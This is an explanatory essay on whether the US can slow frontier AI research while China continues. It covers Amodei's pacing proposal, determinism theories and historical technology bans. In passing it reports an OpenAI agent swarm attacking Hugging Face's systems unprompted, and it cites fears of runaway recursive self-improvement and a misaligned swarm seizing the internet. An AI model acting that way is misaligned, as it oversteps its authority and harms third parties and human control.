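# Technological Determinism and Unilateral Restraint: Can a Country Slow AI Research When Its Rivals Will Not?

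## The argument that a country cannot slow down alone

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops along a path people can barely alter, and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. One such claim, often made in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), is that if one country slows its AI research, a rival will build the same systems anyway, so the slowdown gains nothing and may give the rival the lead. The country is usually the United States and the rival China. The claim is used to argue against unilateral restraint, which means slowing, pausing or giving up a technology without any promise that rivals will do the same. It concerns research on frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time.

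Some people who argue that a country cannot slow AI research alone also think the research is dangerous. The argument is their reason for continuing anyway, so it matters a good deal whether the argument is sound.

### The dispute in late 2026

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to.

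He proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He set out three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

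Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. If they slow down more than that, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). He concluded that the lead should be as large as possible. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that in the same essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

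In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that three other heads of AI companies expressed support for the September proposal: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too.

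American politicians were less receptive. President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a softer position than either. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that he wanted AI labs to answer for what they create and thought it important to stay ahead of China.

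Qi argued in the *Global Times*, a newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, that Amodei and Johnson both want to contain China. In Qi's account, Amodei would do this by slowing everybody while the United States is ahead, and Johnson by refusing to slow at all. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States pursues "technological hegemony in AI". Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to do it.

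The debate continued at a forum in Hong Kong, which Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, dates to 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. The *South China Morning Post* reported the session, and Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* adds that Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, but not AI progress as a whole. His position is closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggest, since Amodei's speed limits are also meant for systems that improve themselves without limit. The Chinese government also acknowledges the danger. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that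 Premier Li Qiang had warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology".

Nearly everyone in this debate stands to gain from the position they take. Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download for free, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the *Global Times*. Chip controls would hurt those competitors, and Anthropic asked for them long before it asked for pacing. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on the company's behalf, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Alberto mentions a more cynical reading, that the September essay is marketing ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering.

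Companies that want fewer rules have also cited competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the industry invoked the race to win export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese dominance as AI's greatest single risk. On the Chinese side, Gao advises the state and was defending its industry, which is short of the chips Amodei wants to withhold.

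This doesn't make any of them wrong, but it does make their word alone poor evidence, even about their own conduct. Amodei and Altman both said in November that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman added that this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage, which is at least not a claim one would expect from someone selling a product.

### What there is to slow

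Developers build a frontier model in two stages. In pre-training, a very large program learns from an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, developers refine the model with specialised data and practice on tasks. Computing power has shifted towards post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

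Both stages run on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. In a policy paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic ranks computing power, or "compute", as the most important ingredient of frontier models. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic and repeated in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the Chinese maker Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. But Chinese labs also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres.

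The obvious way to slow AI research is to restrict chips, because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories and a government can count them. Chips also need electricity, and China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies to people who find this alarming that power is of little use without chips to consume it.

Skilled people are harder to keep in one country, though so far most have stayed in America. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Salaries at leading Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of American ones, and DeepSeek, one of the best known, had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

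Data is the input that spreads most easily between rivals. Labs in both countries pre-train on much the same internet, and a lab that is behind can learn from the leader's finished product through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A government that slows its own labs therefore also affects how much their followers can learn from them.

### Slowing, pausing, prohibiting

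The public argument conflates slowing, pausing and prohibiting AI research. A country slows research when it lets capabilities grow at a lower rate, for example by limiting the compute that goes into new models or the use of AI to automate the research. It pauses research when it stops that growth for a time, and prohibits research when it bans a line of work with no date for resuming it. A prohibition could cover only attempts to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field of thought, and let all other research continue. Johnson objected to a moratorium, which is a pause. Amodei had written that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

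ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats longer delays before releasing a finished model as a separate case, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. Such delays make the industry look slower to outsiders and give rivals later access to outputs they might train on, but they do not slow the research.

What a country expects in return also matters. In unilateral restraint, a country holds back without requiring anything of its rival. In conditional restraint, it holds back only while it sees its rival doing the same. In agreed restraint, both sides promise to hold back, and they then need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping to the limits.

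Amodei's plan contains more unilateral restraint than it may seem to. Companies in democratic countries would agree with one another to coordinate, but China has promised nothing, so the slowdown is unilateral with respect to China. The plan's ceiling does not make the slowdown conditional on Chinese restraint, because the slowdown ends if China gets too close, however China behaves. Only the last step, global coordination, requires China's agreement, and the American and Chinese governments have so far got no further than a new channel for talks and incident reports.

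### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument against slowing down alone has four premises.

1. Someone will build the technology.
2. The rival will go on whatever we do.
3. It would catch or pass us within the time that matters.
4. That outcome is worse for us than going on at full speed, with all the risks of speed.

Therefore we should not slow down unless the rival does.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If nobody is going to build the technology, there is no race to lose. If the rival would slow down when the leader does, the leader may be able to slow down without losing its place. If the rival continues but stays behind for as long as the lead matters, the leader loses only part of its margin. And if being overtaken is bad, but less bad than what may go wrong at full speed, slowing down is still the better option. Because the argument fails if any one premise is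 false, anyone relying on it has to be confident that all four are true together, which is much harder than being confident of each separately.

Even if the argument fails, it does not follow that a slowdown is wise. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons do not depend on China. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. This is a fair request, because the answer would show how much of his case depends on competition with China.

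Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is the strongest form of premise 4. It assumes that a lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage, large enough for the leader to impose its will on all rivals. Amodei's language is close to this. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, quotes the phrases "grave danger" and "militarily existential" from his writing about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

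That last question seems to me the strongest challenge to the argument, because whatever makes winning more valuable also makes the race riskier. Amodei himself worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Premise 3 can be false of a short slowdown and true of a long one. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and works at half speed for a year, while the rival keeps up the leader's old pace. The leader loses six months of progress and is still two months ahead. After a second year like that, it is four months behind. Amodei's ceiling is meant to limit the slowdown enough that the leader stays ahead. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more". Parrack (2026), in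 *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the real US advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, which a count of months misses.

But hardly anyone will say how large a lead would be enough to permit a slowdown. Qian asked people in Washington what counts as being far ahead and got no clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better. If premise 3 assumes this, it is no longer a forecast that evidence could count against, and no lead would ever be large enough to permit a slowdown.

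"The rival will go on" can mean that it will keep trying or that it will keep up its speed, and premise 2 requires something close to the second. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. The labs learn from American outputs, methods and published ideas, so they might slow down when American labs do, even if they intend to continue.

Gao's remarks in Hong Kong support the weaker reading. But he was giving an adviser's view of what China should do, and he was answering Americans who had paired their slowdown with a demand for tighter chip controls. He did not say what Beijing would do if offered a slowdown without the controls. Both sides can also use the argument. A Chinese official who hears Trump and Johnson has good reason to accept premise 2 about the United States, and if he acts on it, the premise becomes true of China too.

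Premise 1 gets the least discussion, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. Amodei took it for granted in an essay at the start of 2026, saying that others will go ahead regardless, according to Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yet in November Amodei wrote that the size of AI's risks is something "we could change with our actions". In Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued against a slowdown and called AI a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable natural force. Both men think people can decide how AI develops, and neither wants to stop it. Amodei also says that stopping is infeasible, so he is a determinist about whether the technology arrives but not about what it will be like.

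## Technological determinism and what it implies for one country

Technological determinism covers several claims, and a person can accept some without the others, as Amodei does. Premise 1, that someone will build the technology, gets its plausibility from at least three of them: that technology develops in a fixed sequence, that it escapes human control, and that humanity will sooner or later obtain every capability it can. These three claims imply quite different things for a country considering a slowdown.

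### Fixed sequence, lost control, eventual completion

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology advances in a fixed sequence. A society must have the hand-mill before it can have the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Inventions are rarely far ahead of their time; nobody in 1700, for example, tried to get power from atoms. And many scientists, he thought, could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

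He saw two constraints behind this: people can build only what they roughly understand and what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but no one could build a useful one until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

Heilbroner did not think this was proof. He also limited the claim to societies that want to develop such technology, and gave examples of societies that did not, or that stopped. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but it did not become established in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, largely with government support.

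Even if technologies can only be developed in a fixed order, a society may still stop at one of the steps. For AI, a fixed order slightly strengthens the case for restraint. If superintelligence can only be reached through something like today's models, slowing work on those models delays everything that comes after them, because researchers have no other route to take.

Heilbroner also thought determinism described a particular period of history. Markets and science had set off rapid technical change, while the agencies that might guide it were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public gained far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On this view, technology looks autonomous because governments are too weak to guide it, and they can become stronger.

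The claim that technology escapes control has a different history. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) examined it as a theme in political thought. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe groups Winner with two other writers of that generation. Lewis Mumford wrote that "the Machine" drives society, with people as its cogs. Jacques Ellul held that people do choose, but under pressure to adopt whatever works best. Winner added that a society that keeps inventing things risks drifting through unintended consequences, with neither human choices nor any inner logic of technology deciding where it ends up.

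The idea that technology drifts without anyone steering it weakens the case for trying to win an AI race. If nobody controls the technology, the winner doesn't control it either, so it is hard to see why a rival's victory would be so much worse than one's own. Premise 4 depends on that difference. The idea also doesn't predict who will build what.

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the claim closest to premise 1. His technological completion conjecture holds that, if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify which technology will provide each capability. If researchers neglect one line of work, they may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected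 line so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A lasting ban on superintelligence would try to bring about the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what they set out to prove.

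But the "if" gives a single country less room than it might seem to, because slowing one field at home does not end the world's research. If the conjecture is true, the capability will still arrive, and pacing is meant only to delay it. Bostrom says that the long run can be easier to predict than the short run. He compares it to a journey in which the traveller's position after one hour is hard to predict, though everyone knows she will have arrived after five. Arguments about a slowdown of a year or two are about the short run.

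### Dafoe's mechanism

A common objection to determinism is that machines don't do anything by themselves, and that every episode in the history of technology involves people with interests and ideas making decisions. Dafoe accepts this and tries to explain why those decisions add up to such regular patterns, with a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which is competing in the race that he and his colleagues advise on, but he developed the theory earlier, as an academic.

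In Dafoe's account, groups choose different technologies and different ways of living with them, and their values determine these individual choices. But a way of living needs resources to survive, and more to spread, so groups compete for wealth and sometimes fight. A group that adopts a useful technology gains an advantage, and the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds of competition, most of the surviving societies use the technology, even if hardly anyone wanted that outcome. Dafoe answers the old objection to determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

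Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years from the early seventeenth century, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Matchlock guns stayed in use, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology, but the country certainly stopped keeping up with European weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new regime took power and set about learning everything it could from the West.

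Japan's choice therefore lasted only until foreigners ended it, though that took about two centuries. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and that a state on the steppes of Asia could not have held out nearly so long. How long a country can hold out seems to depend on how exposed it is, and can't be worked out from the mechanism alone.

Usually nobody has to send warships, because governments see the danger coming and adapt beforehand. Dafoe compares this with aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. If he is right, much of the pressure on a country comes from its leaders' beliefs about their rivals, and those beliefs can be mistaken. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, notes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that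 military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without saying so. A government that relies on such people to understand war may feel more pressure than its rivals exert.

Dafoe sets conditions on when determinism holds, and the most important is scale. He observes that scholars who study technology through particular people and decisions tend to conclude that human choice matters most, while those who study centuries and whole civilisations tend towards determinism. He thinks both can be right, just as wind explains the ripples on a pond and the Moon explains the tides. Determinism fits long periods and whole systems much better than single decisions.

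Technological determinism is weakest at explaining single decisions over short periods, such as a decision by the United States to slow AI research for a year or two. But this decision would be unusually large. The long-run patterns in Dafoe's history come from many societies competing over many generations, where no single choice matters much. Only two countries and a handful of companies lead frontier AI research, so a choice by any one of them changes the system itself.

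Another condition is that the technology must help whoever adopts it. Competition does not favour capability for its own sake, and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face is no obvious advantage to its owner. But this kind of selection works through failures, after they have happened. In his thesis, Dafoe placed a further layer of selection above military and economic competition, namely whether a civilisation can survive in its environment. A civilisation that did well against its neighbours could still fail to survive in its environment. His theory therefore allows for competition that pushes everyone into something ruinous.

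Under this mechanism, a country also benefits from having the technology when the pressure comes, not from inventing it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes this point with electricity, cars and computers. Their pioneers got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly moved, and today every developed country has all three. The essay argues that a country two years behind in AI would likewise have slightly worse AI. It makes an exception for recursive self-improvement so fast that a six-month lead becomes unbeatable overnight. It describes this as unlikely and adds that nobody would have time to correct the system's faults, so the people with the most reason to race would also have the most reason to worry about control. The essay predates GPT-5, and Amodei says the self-improvement loop has now begun. That is still far from an overnight jump, but it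 makes the exception harder to dismiss.

### What simultaneous invention can and cannot prove

Most of the direct evidence for inevitability consists of inventions that several people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and several inventors produced a light bulb. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

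The sociologist Robert Merton described the conditions more fully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem, either because of some social need or because their science has led them there. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) goes further, suggesting that if history were replayed, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who went back to the 1922 list and found that the inventors on it were more or less interchangeable.

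This is good evidence that individuals are replaceable, so a researcher who leaves an AI lab on principle will probably not prevent any discovery. It is weaker evidence that countries are replaceable. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France independently predicted the planet Neptune in the 1840s, but both relied on European astronomy, using the same theory of gravity and the same irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Merton's condition about attention also matters, because a government that slows a field down is trying to change how many people work on it and with what resources.

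Another flaw in the list is that it contains only inventions that somebody made, and collecting more cases would not fix this. Ogburn and Thomas gathered their cases from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, as Kelly describes in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Such records omit any useful things that people could have invented in 1850 but that nobody has thought of since. Because nobody can count the possible inventions, nobody can work out what share of them gets made.

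Late inventions hint at what may be missing. The science writer Matt Ridley mentions the wheeled suitcase, for which Bernard Sadow applied for a patent in 1970, long after people had both wheels and suitcases. A determinist can answer, and may well be right, that there was little demand until large airports made people walk a long way with their luggage. But if an invention counts as ripe only once somebody has made it, no evidence could disprove the theory. Heilbroner himself admitted that people arguing about technical sequences can easily assume that what came next had to come next.

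Dafoe applies ripeness to AI in a way that is easier to test. Researchers had the key ideas for training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, long before computing was cheap enough for the ideas to have much effect. Once it was, any doctoral student could try them, so the breakthrough could hardly have come much earlier or later than it did. This argument is convincing for ideas but less so for frontier models, because a doctoral student cannot train one, and the price and supply of computing power depend on a few factories that governments already regulate.

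### Bicycles, power grids and bombs

The social construction of technology, a school that Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker founded in the 1980s with a study of the bicycle, opposes determinism. In the 1870s athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring to ride, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. Makers tried various designs for these riders. They first offered air-filled tyres as a cure for vibration, and the low "safety" bicycle with these tyres won only after people had come to see them as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker argue that whether a machine counts as working depends on which group is judging it.

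Determinists reply that the bicycle ended up looking much the same everywhere. The disputes were real, but a design that was both safer and faster had a large advantage over the others, and it is hard to imagine the high-wheeler surviving alongside it for a century. The study also doesn't suggest that there might have been no bicycles. Its evidence is about the form a technology takes and whose needs that form serves. Pacing is meant to influence both of these in AI, so the constructivists' work can be useful to Amodei even if determinists are right that the technology will arrive regardless.

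Some critics of determinism also have a political motive: they dislike people excusing a harmful technology by saying they had no choice. Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, a belief he regards as undemocratic. Dafoe answers that a naive view of what people can change doesn't help them either, because they will spend their efforts where the system is most resistant to change.

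The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two schools, arguing that large technical systems gain momentum. They are easy to shape when young, but as they grow, owners invest money in them, workers train for them and cities grow around them, until changing course becomes very expensive. If so, anyone who wants to restrain a technology should do it early. Dafoe accepts that momentum exists but thinks people exaggerate it. He believes most technologies won because they were better value, and would have won from other starting points too. One of his examples comes from Hughes's own work. Britain long kept small local electricity systems, which suited its tradition of local government, until the strain of war made them too costly and it moved to a national grid.

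In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the idea of inevitability by arguing that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Building one, they argued, takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. American weapon designers told them in interviews how much their work depended on judgement and on learning from older colleagues. If designing stopped and the last experienced designers retired, a later generation would have the documents without the skill, and would have to reinvent the bomb more than copy it. History gives the idea some support. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from a spy, and Britain had sent scientists to the wartime project, yet both needed years of work to build their own bombs.

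The first inventors of nuclear weapons did succeed, and anyone rebuilding them would start with better machines and computers. They would also know that the weapons can be built, which removes the greatest uncertainty. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew this and did not claim that uninvention would be permanent. Dafoe could add that even Japan's retreat from firearms lasted only until outsiders arrived with better ones.

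The idea of tacit knowledge applies to only part of AI. Training a frontier model probably takes a good deal of know-how that its developers have never written down. But a finished model is a file that others can copy and run without the people who trained it, so there is little prospect of uninventing models that anyone can already download. A slowdown concerns models that do not exist yet, and it still matters who has the skill to train those.

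### From "someone, eventually" to a policy

Even if the completion conjecture is true and somebody will eventually build superintelligence, it does not follow that China will, or that it will happen by any particular date. Suppose ten equally good groups each have an independent 10% chance per year of reaching some breakthrough. On average, one of them gets there after about a year and a half. If one group stops, the average wait grows by about a month, so that group has good reason to think its sacrifice pointless. With only two such groups, the average wait is a little over five years, and it becomes ten if one stops. The breakthrough is certain to come eventually in both cases, so a long-run determinist would describe them in the same way, but a government would see an important difference. Real AI labs are neither equal nor independent, but the number of serious contenders matters for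 them too, and premise 1 does not mention it.

The form a technology takes and the safeguards around it are not predetermined either. Bostrom says that the results of obtaining every capability may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on the laws and culture around them, on people's choices and on chance. He adds that a society need not use every capability it has. Dafoe is more doubtful about how much anyone can influence these outcomes. The seatbelt could in principle have come before the car, but to change the order of technologies deliberately, somebody has to find two workable paths, foresee where each leads, and persuade people with money to take the better one. He also points out that companies want controllable AI anyway, because their customers do. Safety-minded researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements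 of their answers, but Dafoe guesses that the market might have produced it two years later without them.

He offers this to show how little the researchers may have changed. Two years is very little to somebody who studies centuries, but it is a long time in a race where people measure the lead in months. Having a safety method two years earlier could matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrive during those two years.

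Premise 1 therefore counts against a slowdown only if it means that somebody else will soon build the same systems, about as quickly and no more safely, if the United States holds back. Neither the fixed sequence nor the completion conjecture supports that claim. Dafoe's mechanism supports part of it, because it gives a reason to expect growing pressure on a country that goes without something useful while its rivals adopt it. A country that gave up a very useful technology for good might well face what Japan faced in 1853. A country that delays it by a year or two runs a smaller risk, and how much smaller depends on what its rivals can do in that time.

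## When prohibitions on a technology have held

Some prohibitions on particular technologies have held for decades, including a ban on chemicals that were effective and very profitable. Others failed, one of them on the first day of a war. The prohibitions that held are evidence against the claim that people sooner or later build everything they can.

The table compares eight attempts to prohibit a technology. Each applied to a whole group of states or scientists, so they are poor evidence about a country that holds back alone. But they do test premise 1, that someone will build the technology, and they indicate what a country would need to turn its own slowdown into a shared one.

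| Prohibition | What it covered | Usefulness | Clarity of the line | Who could make it | Check on cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Dropping explosives from the air, for five years | Low in 1899, high by 1914 | Clear | Any industrial state | None, but bombing is visible | Lapsed before the First World War |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Use, later also possession | Moderate | Clear | Any state with a chemical industry | None at first, inspectors from 1997 | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
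| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Sinking merchant ships before their crews were safe | Very high | Clear | Naval powers | None, but sinkings are visible | Collapsed between 1939 and 1941 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation, 1968 | New nuclear arsenals | Very high | Fairly clear | Few states at first, dozens later | Inspectors, satellites, spies | Nine nuclear states today |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | High for science | Fairly clear | A small number of laboratories | Colleagues and funders | Held for seven months, until safety rules replaced it |
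| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | High, but with substitutes | Clear | A few chemical companies | Trade records, air measurements | Almost complete phase-out |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Low | Clear | Advanced militaries | None | No known systematic use |
| Human germline editing | Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | Low so far | Clear | Many laboratories and clinics | Ethics boards, journals, police | One known breach, in 2018 |

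### How much states wanted what they gave up

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Washington think tank CNAS review the history of attempts to restrict weapons and divide the conditions for success into two groups. States have to want the restriction, which depends on how much military value they see in the weapon and how horrible they find it. The restriction also has to be workable, which depends on how clearly it defines what is prohibited, whether states can check that others comply, and how many of them have to join.

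The balloon declaration was workable enough, but states stopped wanting it. Delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 first agreed to ban bombing from balloons permanently. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, then persuaded them to limit the ban to five years. He argued that nobody could yet steer a balloon well enough to hit a target, but that a later invention might make attack from the air accurate and so shorten wars. When a second conference took up the declaration in 1907, aircraft could fly under control, and several great powers, including Germany and France, declined to renew it. Four years later an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya.

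The submarine rules required navies to give up the submarine's main advantage, surprise. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to bring the crew and passengers to a place of safety. To do this it had to surface, where the ship could sink it with a single gun or radio for help. Germany accepted the rules in 1936. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. The United States had entered the First World War largely because Germany sank ships this way, yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor it ordered its submarines to do the same to Japan.

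*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on how AI developers could back up their promises, lists clear lines first among the conditions for arms control, but both of these failures had them. Clarity seems to matter most where states already have some reason to hold back, as they did with poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poison gas but not possessing it, and many members reserved the right to retaliate. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves them to work out how much, where and against whom.

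Countries refrained from using chemical weapons in large part because they feared retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned possession and set up an inspectorate, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The ban has reduced the use of chemical weapons but has not ended it, since Syria kept using them after it joined in 2013.

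Blinding lasers were an easier case because few commanders had asked for them and the ban let armies keep every laser they relied on. Armies can still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily. In 1995, a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale and the US Army was developing a similar weapon, which it cancelled in the month that states adopted the ban.

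### Few makers, and something to use instead

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of countries giving up a useful technology. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once used in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. A small number of companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Members of the protocol agreed not to trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed outside lost customers and suppliers. Rich members also paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

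In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising again. A year later, another group traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The scientists could detect the violation by measuring the air, so they didn't need permission to enter a factory.

The record on nuclear weapons is harder to judge. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. There are nine today. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon opinion piece, counts this as a failure, because five states had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified and four more have acquired it since. That is a little unfair to the treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined it, and Israel had probably built its first weapons before it took effect in 1970. Of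 the four, only North Korea joined, and it later left. On the other hand, Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline for judging the treaty, since many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one.

Free Beacon argues that most American allies stopped short of building nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered less than American power. This is largely right, though inspections helped the United States see which countries it had to press. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. The treaty is also an awkward precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because it let the leading powers keep their arsenals while restraining everyone else, and a pause on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders.

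Neither of the two biology cases rests on a worldwide treaty. The recombinant DNA case is the closest in the table to pacing. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and they expected to be allowed to resume soon.

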